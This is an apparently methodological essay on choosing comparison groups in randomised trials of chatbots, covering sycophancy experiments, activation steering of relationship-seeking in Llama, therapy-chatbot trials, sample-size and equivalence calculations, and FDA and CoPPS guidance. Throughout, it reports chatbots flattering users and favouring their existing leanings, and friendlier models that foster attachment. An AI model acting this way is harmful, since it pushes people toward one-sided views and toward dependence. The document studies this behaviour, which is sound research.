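The trial probably can't show whether sycophancy made people less satisfied than they would have been with no AI. Its no-AI arm could in principle settle this, but the main paper doesn't compare that arm with any of the chatbots. Participants in that arm also completed only the first and last surveys, and the paper lists satisfaction among the outcomes measured during the three weeks.

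Outcomes in the final survey, such as feeling understood by others, can be compared between the chatbot arms and the no-AI arm. Dropout could complicate this comparison, because it was 15.7% in the chatbot arms and 10% in the no-AI arm. The paper reports no significant difference in dropout across conditions, but its test statistic and p-value fit a comparison of three groups, not four, so the test apparently left out the no-AI arm. The two rates are also not quite comparable, because chatbot participants counted as dropouts if they missed even one session.

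*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows how much a comparison group without AI can change a study's conclusion. The researchers had about 1,500 American adults each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how much to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned each decision to no chat, a short chat with an ordinary version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, or a chat with a version told to help the participant feel confident in their leaning.

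Even the ordinary chatbots were sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations they raised supported the user's leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together after an ordinary chat than after no chat. The extra sycophancy weakened this convergence but did not push people significantly further apart than no chat did. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push people apart.

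The more sycophantic chatbot left people closer to their first inclination than the other chatbot did, but this difference alone doesn't show that talking to a sycophantic chatbot makes people more extreme than they would otherwise be. Regression to the mean can't explain the convergence, because people in the no-chat condition had also stated a leaning.

People in the no-chat condition went straight to their decision, so a few minutes of extra thought could account for some of the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann think this unlikely because longer chats did not bring more convergence. But people largely chose how long to chat, and all chats lasted between 2.5 and 4 minutes.

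An ordinary chatbot also makes a poor neutral comparison. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. An unmodified GPT behaved much like a version told to confirm the user's guess, so comparing only those two would have suggested that confirmation makes no difference. When people instead saw random examples that fitted the true rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share with the unmodified GPT.

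*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study compared this chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one. Some of the difference may therefore come from the anti-sycophantic chatbot encouraging people to apologise.

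### Setting the strength of a behaviour inside the model

An instruction can make a chatbot friendlier, but researchers can't easily control by how much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, instead adjusted a model's internal activations to vary its relationship-seeking. This includes showing humour and emotion, claiming personal experiences and expressing an interest in the user.

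A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers, or activations, to the next. Kirk and colleagues took Llama 3.1, a model whose internals are open to researchers, and changed the activations at one of its middle layers:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, and λ sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, at λ = 1 it openly seeks a relationship, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers found the vector using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

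Raising the steering strength λ by one unit increased relationship-seeking by 2.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Equivalent instructions increased it by 0.8 points in GPT-4o and 1.8 in Claude. When simulated users asked the model to change its style, steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points, while models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4. But this last test used λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any setting in the main trials.

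In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

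| Outcome | Seeking minus avoiding | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | 7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | 0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | 5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health (SDs) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (SDs) | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The intervals for health are narrow, so this is good evidence that a friendlier model made little difference to the average person's mental health over a month. Every arm had a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show whether talking to AI for a month affects mental health.

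The dose-response curves, which plot each outcome against λ, were nonlinear. People found the model most engaging and felt most attached to it at λ = 0.5. Researchers comparing strengths of 0 and 0.5 could therefore conclude that relationship-seeking increases attachment, while researchers comparing 0.5 and 1 could conclude that it reduces it. Because the study tested only five strengths, the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

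An average can also hide an effect. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the model or leave immediately, and 44% said goodbye. The average rate didn't differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. But 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other models.

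People rated the friendlier, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They gradually found the friendlier models less engaging and the colder ones more engaging. A one-session experiment would therefore have greatly overstated the lasting appeal of the friendlier models.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependency by counting people whose liking for the model fell over the month while their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The comparison is randomised, but "dependency" is a strong word for the pattern. Liking had further to fall with the relationship-seeking models because it started higher, and people still found these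 models more engaging in the twentieth session.

The researchers did not randomise how often people used the model. They ran a separate study in which 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session and answered a survey about a month later. People who discussed politics for a month scored 0.09 SDs better on emotional health than people who discussed it once, while a month of emotional conversations made no detectable difference.

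Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session, even if their starting scores are similar. The randomised comparison shows only that emotional health was 0.06 SDs lower after a month of emotional topics than after a month of political ones.

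### A therapy chatbot against ordinary ChatGPT

Changing one behaviour in one model is very different from comparing two products. ChatMind, the therapy app that Kuta and colleagues tested, has its own design, session structure and way of signing in, so a difference between it and ChatGPT could come from any of these. The trial found no clear difference to explain:

| Outcome | ChatMind v. questionnaires only (d) | ChatGPT v. questionnaires only (d) | ChatMind v. ChatGPT (d, 95% interval) |
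|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, main questionnaire | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |
| Depression, severity and impairment | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.13 (−0.51 to 0.25) |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Negative figures mean a greater fall in symptoms or, in the last row, in well-being. Only the first two figures in the top row are statistically significant. The interval beside them is still consistent with a moderate advantage for either chatbot.

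The ChatGPT arm also resembled therapy, because the researchers told people to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The trial therefore compared ChatMind's structured sessions with therapy improvised by ChatGPT.

Depression did not fall in the questionnaire-only arm, which fits a sample that the researchers had not selected for symptoms. But participants knew their assigned arm, and everyone was to receive ChatMind after three weeks, so the questionnaire-only arm was effectively a waiting list. The researchers also told people in that arm not to use any chatbot for psychological help in the meantime. Disappointment or postponed self-help could explain part of both chatbots' advantage over this arm, but not why the two chatbots had similar results.

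The paper gives two sets of figures for how many people stayed in the study:

| Arm | Completed follow-up, according to the text | Did not drop out, according to the table of participants |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind | 28 of 44 (64%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| ChatGPT | 36 of 60 (60%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Questionnaires only | 28 of 43 (65%) | 24 of 43 (56%) |

The paper also reports a test for unequal dropout, and recalculating it gives the published result only with the figures in the right-hand column. Perhaps "dropout" there includes people who answered the final questionnaire but broke some other rule. If it includes only people who didn't answer the questionnaire, the result for ChatMind is based on final answers from 15 people, and the analysis had to rely on assumptions about the other 29.

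An earlier trial favoured the therapy chatbot. In *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 148 Chinese students with symptoms of depression to three groups for a week. One group used XiaoE, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Another discussed the same daily themes with Xiaoai, a general chatbot built for small talk, and the third read an e-book and articles about depression. After the week, depression scores were lower with XiaoE than with either alternative, and they remained lower after a month.

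The trials differ in many ways, including who took part, but differences between the general chatbots may explain much of the contrast. In 2021, when He and colleagues ran their trial, a chatbot made for small talk probably had little useful to say about self-esteem, whereas GPT-4o can improvise a reasonable counselling session. A therapy chatbot's advantage over "a general chatbot" therefore depends heavily on the year of the trial. XiaoE may also have occupied people more than Xiaoai did, because it sent daily reminders and asked them to keep a gratitude journal.

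### Personalisation and the parts of persuasion

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, one received a profile based on a long survey, and one received no information about the user.

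As the days passed, people in every arm felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate with and without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but the trial did not vary exposure because everyone had five sessions. Answering the same questions every day, or a growing wish to be polite about the chatbot, could also raise the ratings.

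The comparison shows that memory added almost nothing to the growing closeness, though researchers testing only the memory version could easily have attributed the growth to memory. People rated both personalised versions as much better tailored to them (d of 0.67 and 0.79), so the lack of an effect on closeness was not because the personalisation was too subtle to notice.

After the first session, people with the memory version of the chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the plain version (d = −0.35). The paper's discussion suggests that users may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them already. That could apply to the version with the survey profile, which showed a similar drop, but the memory version had no stored information about users on the first day.

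A better explanation, given in a footnote to the paper, is that the memory version already had instructions on how to personalise its replies and the plain version did not. These instructions may have changed the memory version's manner in a way that made its advice less welcome. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers could give both versions the same instructions and supply summaries of earlier sessions to only one.

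Kirk and colleagues also found that memory made little difference, although participants noticed it. They rated how well the model remembered earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory did make the model seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100. In the AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, giving GPT-4o personal information made people slightly more likely to follow its suggestions.

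Results on personalised persuasion are mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Matz and colleagues, in which people found messages more persuasive when ChatGPT had tailored them to the reader's psychological profile. They also cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalisation had a small effect compared with changing the model's training or its rhetorical strategy. Tailoring may well matter more in a single advertisement than in a conversation, where people can raise their own concerns and the model can respond.

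Researchers can also remove one part of a persuasive conversation and keep the rest, as Costello and colleagues did when they told an AI to argue against conspiracy theories without using evidence. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* separates two parts of sycophancy: choosing facts that support the user and validating the user. The one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the validation made the chat more enjoyable.

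This result helps explain why one study can find that sycophancy affects opinions and another that it mainly affects how people feel about the chatbot. If it holds more widely, making a chatbot less encouraging might not moderate its users' opinions unless developers also changed which facts it presented. Conlon and Schwardmann add that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes in this research, though deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable versions sometimes did.

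### One change brings others with it

Researchers rarely manage to change just one behaviour. A chatbot told to agree with people may also write longer replies, sound warmer or ask fewer questions. Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbot only to support the user's leaning, but it also became more flattering in all 30 tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies, which may have made them shorter or more stilted, even though both versions had the same style instructions.

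Steering doesn't avoid the problem. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model on a sycophancy benchmark, its score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects they attribute to relationship-seeking may be due to flattery. Researchers can measure length, warmth and flattery in the conversations to detect such differences, but adjusting for them afterwards is risky because they also depend on what the user wrote. It is safer to build another version that is equally warm but doesn't flatter, and randomly assign some participants to it.

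Users also change the conversation by answering differently. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how much more likely the chatbot was to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning, first in its reply to a standard opening message and then over whole conversations:

| Version | First reply | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23 percentage points | 29 percentage points |
| More sycophantic | 66 percentage points | 59 percentage points |
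| Difference between versions | 43 percentage points | 30 percentage points |

The versions differed less over whole conversations than in their first replies. People may have asked the more sycophantic version for counterarguments, or it may have run out of supporting arguments. Either way, testing the instruction on single messages would have overstated how differently the two versions responded to people.

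Two versions of a chatbot can lead users to write different things, which makes a version's effect harder to attribute to the chatbot's own words. This isn't a flaw in the randomisation, since a change in what users write is part of a version's effect. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster with the version that had memory, though they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If they had also felt better, the memory or the disclosure could have been responsible. Researchers could separate the two by showing other people fixed transcripts.

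Companies replace the models that researchers test. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, people on ChatGPT's free plan switched automatically to a smaller model when they reached their message limit, so that arm did not use a single model throughout. Kirk and colleagues' trial is easier to repeat because Llama's weights are open, but the model is much smaller than the leading ones.

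Researchers can check whether newer models behave like the one they tested. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The median 2025 model matched a strength of λ = 0.28, not far below the level at which people became most attached.

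Such checks compare what models write, but people may still respond differently to similar wording from a model that gives better advice. Testing this requires randomising which model people use as well as how it behaves. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and found that their results did not depend on the model.

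## Matching the comparison group to the claim

In the invented trial, the assistant reduces loneliness by 3.4 points more than no treatment, 2.4 points more than word games and 1.0 point more than a sham chat. All three figures are correct, but each supports a different claim. The table lists claims researchers commonly make, the fewest arms that can support each, and the main rival explanation the comparison leaves open.

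| Claim | Fewest arms needed | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Users improve | The assistant alone, with measurements before and after | Anything else that happened: regression to the mean, recovery, repeated questioning |
| Access to the assistant helps | Assistant and untreated arm | Polite answers from users; disappointment or postponed self-help among people who wait |
| It helps more than another use of the time | Assistant and matched activity | People expected more from the assistant |
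| Its content helps beyond conversation | Assistant and sham chat | The sham was duller or worse in other ways, or people expected less from it |
| This behaviour causes the effect | Two versions of the assistant that differ in the behaviour | Something else changed with it, such as warmth or length |
| Belief in AI causes the effect | One tool under two descriptions | The description prompted polite answers or changed more than belief |

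The claim that access to an assistant helps can include the effects of attention and hope, because people who get access get those too. But when a company claims that its therapeutic method helps, attention and hope are rival explanations for any improvement. Whichever comparison researchers choose, they also need an untreated arm to tell whether people ended up better or worse off than they would have without the assistant.

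*Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials* (Goldberg, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts comparison groups into 11 types and grades them from Class V (no treatment) to Class I. The top class includes trials that remove one component of an app, but the paper notes that these give strong evidence only about that component, not the whole app. Druart and colleagues prefer not to rank comparison groups on a single scale, since each serves a different aim. That seems better, because comparing a chatbot with even an excellent sham doesn't show a clinic whether offering the chatbot is better than offering nothing.

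### What each claim costs to test

For a comparison of two equal arms, the standard approximation is

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from setting power, the chance of detecting the difference, at 80%. With an SD of 10, the formula gives about 1,570 divided by the square of the difference. If baseline scores correlate at r with final scores, adjusting for them multiplies this number by 1 − r², which is 0.51 when r is 0.7.

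| Assistant compared with | Difference | People per arm | With baseline adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 3.4 | 136 | 70 |
| Word games | 2.4 | 273 | 139 |
| Sham chat | 1.0 | 1,570 | 801 |

With baseline adjustment, a trial comparing the intervention with no treatment would need 140 people in total. A trial with all four arms, each large enough to detect a one-point step, would need about 3,200.

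These figures assume that everyone answers the final questionnaire, that scores vary equally in every arm and that the researchers guessed the difference correctly. If a quarter of participants drop out, the researchers must enrol 1,068 people per arm to finish with 801, and the larger sample doesn't remove any bias that the dropout causes. If the true advantage over the sham is 0.7 points instead of 1.0, the required sample size doubles.

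The SD of 10 also describes the whole population, but the invented trial admits only people who score above 50. Their final scores would have an SD of about 7.8, so the comparison with the sham would need about 950 people per arm without baseline adjustment and 801 with it. Adjustment reduces the sample by only about a sixth because screening has already removed much of the variation that adjustment would otherwise account for.

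Repeated measurement reduces the required sample size even more. If researchers average two baseline scores and two final scores, and the scores fluctuate independently, the comparison with the sham needs only about 430 people per arm.

### Why small trials favour weak comparison groups

Suppose a team can afford 136 people per arm and doesn't adjust for baseline. It would have an 80% chance of a significant result against no treatment but only 13% against the sham chat. A team that needs a positive result to publish or raise money therefore has a strong reason to choose the untreated arm, even if nobody intends to mislead.

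The few small trials in which the assistant beats a sham will exaggerate its benefit. With 136 people per arm, a difference must reach about 2.4 points to be significant, so if the true advantage is 1 point, a significant result in the assistant's favour would show at least 2.4 times that. When a paper reports effects much larger than the usual 0.3 or so, Birk and colleagues ask that the rigour of the evidence match the size of the claim.

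Goldberg and colleagues consider an untreated arm reasonable early in a tool's development, when researchers mainly want to know whether the tool has any effect beyond that of time passing. They also warn that developers may discover late that a tool with promising pilot results does no better than a minimal alternative. Including a sham arm in the pilot can show whether people accept the sham before anyone pays for a large trial, though a pilot can't settle whether the tool works better than the sham.

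### Showing that two assistants are equally good

Suppose the assistant comes out 0.5 points ahead of the sham in the same small trial, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 points behind to 2.9 points ahead. The difference isn't significant, but the interval includes both the true advantage of 1.0 and one nearly as large as the assistant's advantage over no treatment. The result therefore doesn't show that the assistant is no better than the sham.

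To show that two arms are practically equal, researchers use an equivalence test. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. With a 95% interval and a margin of 2 points either way, two truly equal chatbots would need about 526 people per arm for an 80% chance of passing. Many researchers use a 90% interval instead, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level and needs about 430 per arm.

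A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. With 1,570 people per arm, a typical result would be a 1.0-point advantage for the assistant over the sham, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The assistant is better because the interval excludes zero, and the two are equivalent within 2 points because the whole interval falls inside that margin.

The conclusion then depends on the size of the margin. A company that chose a 3-point margin when testing a cheaper chatbot as a replacement for the assistant could accept one that kept only 0.4 points of the assistant's 3.4-point advantage over no treatment. Researchers should base the margin on differences users would notice or care about, and keep it well below the benefit they are trying to preserve.

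In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, depression fell with both ordinary ChatGPT and the therapy chatbot. Birk and colleagues describe the falls as comparable, which is true of the averages. But the confidence interval for the difference between them extends to almost half a standard deviation, which is about as large as either chatbot's advantage over questionnaires alone.

Claims that an assistant does no harm need the same treatment. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models would meet even a strict margin of 0.1 standard deviations for emotional health, because its interval extended only 0.05 either way.

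A committee that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised a related question in November 2025, when it discussed chatbots as treatments for depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought trials might need to show that a chatbot working alone performs as well as one with human involvement. This calls for a non-inferiority test, which is one-sided because the chatbot working alone may be better by any amount but must not be worse by more than the margin.

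Carelessness is more dangerous in trials meant to show that two chatbots are equivalent than in trials meant to show that one is better. If people ignore their assigned chatbot or secretly use the other one, the arms become more alike, which makes superiority harder to show and equivalence easier. Researchers often report a second analysis of only the people who used the tool as assigned. Agreement between the two analyses is reassuring, although the people in the second are self-selected.

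### When belief matters more with a good assistant

All these subtractions assume that the effects of belief and behaviour add up. They may not if a good assistant makes better use than a sham of what trusting users tell it. In this version of the invented trial's two-by-two design, belief makes a bigger difference to people who have the real assistant:

| Average fall in loneliness | Told "a new assistant for loneliness" | Told "a basic chatbot" | Effect of the description |
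|---|---|---|---|
| Got the assistant | 8.9 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Got the sham chat | 7.6 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| Effect of the assistant's behaviour | 1.3 | 0.4 | Interaction: 0.9 |

The assistant's behaviour has an effect of 1.3 points among people who believe in it and 0.4 among people who don't, so neither figure is its effect in general. A trial that tells everyone "you may get either chatbot" would probably produce something in between. The factorial trial varies both factors at once, so researchers can detect that the behaviour's effect depends on belief by subtracting one difference from the other (1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9). If the effects added up, the result would be zero.

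This test needs a large sample because the interaction combines the random error of four averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 0.9 points would take about 3,900 people in each of the four groups, or 2,000 with baseline adjustment. With 500 per group and no adjustment, the margin of error would be about 1.75 points either way, so researchers who found no significant interaction could not conclude that the effects are additive.

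Lund and colleagues needed only 46 people because each volunteer received all four combinations of injection and description, which removes stable differences between people from the comparison. Researchers could use the same design for ratings of short replies. It would be much harder to use for month-long outcomes such as loneliness, because participants can't be returned to their original level of loneliness before they try the next chatbot.

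In the jaw-pain experiment, the combined effect fell short of the sum by 1,804 units among the half of volunteers with the largest placebo effects, but not among the other half. Lund and colleagues infer that ordinary trials underestimate drugs most when the placebo response is large. But their calculation would produce some of this pattern by chance. A volunteer who happened to feel more pain after the plain injection would show both a larger placebo effect and a larger shortfall, because both figures use that measurement. Lund and colleagues mention this built-in relationship but still draw the broader conclusion.

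Other experiments suggest that additivity is not a safe assumption. *How Do They Add Up?*, a systematic review of 30 studies that crossed treatments with descriptions, reports that 16 found an interaction and only four found evidence of additivity. The overall risk of bias was high. Such studies have mostly dealt with alcohol and caffeine, according to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, so they provide little evidence about the size or direction of any interaction with chatbots. A practical compromise is to estimate the assistant's effect under the description real users would receive, without assuming the estimate holds under other descriptions.

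### When the total effect is the right figure

A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to people who would otherwise get nothing may not care why it helps. If attention and hope account for 2.4 of the 3.4 points, patients still feel 3.4 points less lonely. Subtracting those 2.4 points would help explain why the chatbot works, but it would not show how much patients benefit overall. *How Do They Add Up?* recommends pragmatic trials, which test a treatment under everyday conditions, for ailments that respond strongly to placebos.

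This is a good argument for including an untreated or usual-care arm, but not for leaving out the stricter ones. Suppose the assistant costs $30 per user and a plain chatbot like the sham costs $10. Compared with nothing, the assistant costs about $9 per point of improvement, which may look like good value. But the plain chatbot provides the first 2.4 points for $10, so the last point costs another $20. A buyer who saw only the total effect would not know about the cheaper option.

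At the FDA committee's meeting, member John Torous questioned the use of waiting lists and other inactive groups in the studies behind a set of evaluations for buyers. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Caroline Pearson, whose institute carried out the evaluations, agreed that the concern was valid, offered to share results by type of comparison group, and said that digital tools help most when people have no other care. That may well be true, and it would matter to a health service with long queues. But studies of such people compare the tool with no care, so the larger benefit could come from attention that any program would provide.

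The total effect measured in a trial also has to match the effect people will get outside it. Participants receive reminders, payment and sometimes human monitoring, and an app may help less without these. The part of the benefit that depends on hope may also shrink if public enthusiasm for AI fades, while the benefit of good advice is more likely to last.

For the same reason, a trial that informs a decision about a real service should use accurate labels. The committee agreed that users should know they are talking to an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that, with accurate labels, people in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment felt about equally heard by the AI and by humans. A service that discloses its AI should plan around that result, not around the AI's advantage when nobody knows who wrote the reply.

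### Deception and withheld help

Researchers can run a sham trial without lying to participants by telling everyone that they will get one of two chatbots and that one lacks a component under study. Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues (2023) recommend plain explanations of this kind in *Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions*. They advise against the word "sham" because the patients they consulted associated it with deceit and thought it could undermine trust.

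The factorial design is harder to defend because researchers give half of the participants a false description and correct it only afterwards. A person who has spent a month confiding in a chatbot may be upset to learn the truth. Researchers can avoid the deception by emphasising different true facts to each group. One group might read that psychologists helped to design the chatbot, and the other that nobody has yet shown that it works. This would probably change expectations less than a false description, so the trial would need more participants.

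Withholding help can also harm participants. Priebe and Toelle (2019), in *Is there a right control condition in mHealth trials?*, argue that health apps mostly deliver established treatments in digital form, so a placebo or waiting-list group is inappropriate when a disease needs prompt treatment. Goldberg and colleagues add that an untreated group may be inappropriate for vulnerable people or places with few services. They suggest giving the comparison group at least some help, such as links to public resources.

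That argument is strongest where researchers know that a treatment works. An untested chatbot may do nothing or do harm, in which case the people without it lose nothing. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues write that trials with a specially designed control are generally considered ethical when no proven treatment exists and the tested one lacks good evidence. Depression has proven treatments, but researchers can let everyone keep their usual care and randomise only what they add to it. The trial then tests whether the chatbot helps when added to usual care, not whether it can replace that care.

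### What guidance asks for

The FDA staff's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes strict matching as typical for trials of mental health devices because placebo responses are high. The control should match the device in everything except its therapeutic element. That includes how long and how often people use it, how easy it is to use, and its sounds, images and game features. According to its disclaimer, the document is neither draft nor final guidance. Two years earlier, Bos and colleagues had found no specific guidance on digital shams from the FDA or in Europe.

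The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members felt that waiting-list controls "may not be ideal" and supported stronger comparison groups. They also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and to measure daily functioning as well as symptoms.

These requests are sensible, but together they require larger trials. A broader group of patients will usually have more varied scores, and if the SD rises from 10 to 12, every sample size in the earlier table grows by 44%. A stronger comparator shrinks the difference between groups, which increases the required sample size further. Developers who follow this advice will need either much bigger trials or better measurements.

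Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues wrote the most detailed recommendations, the CoPPS statement, after three rounds of surveys among specialists in placebos and clinical trials. As in the FDA's paper, the recommended control copies everything except the components under study. They also recommend that researchers define those components beforehand, check participants' expectations before and after treatment starts, record why people leave, and keep the statisticians from knowing which arm is which.

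The statement covers conversation-based and self-management therapies but excludes devices, so applying it to a chatbot that regulators treat as a medical device is partly an analogy. Some items also fit chatbots awkwardly. For example, the statement recommends tailoring both treatments to the individual to the same degree, but tailoring may be what a chatbot trial is testing. In that case, the exemption for components under study would apply. The statement is also meant for trials of whether and how a treatment works under controlled conditions, not for estimates of its effect in everyday use.

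In more recent advice on language models, Birk and colleagues want papers to report the underlying model, its hidden instructions, the interface and the safety filters, because readers can't tell from "we tested ChatGPT" what people used. These details matter just as much for a sham built on the same model. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions*, a set of consensus recommendations, advises choosing the control according to the research question, the ethics and the type of tool. Druart and colleagues plan to judge published chatbot trials similarly, by whether each comparison group suits the study's stated aim. Under their rules, a study without a comparison group will fail if its aim requires one to show cause and effect.
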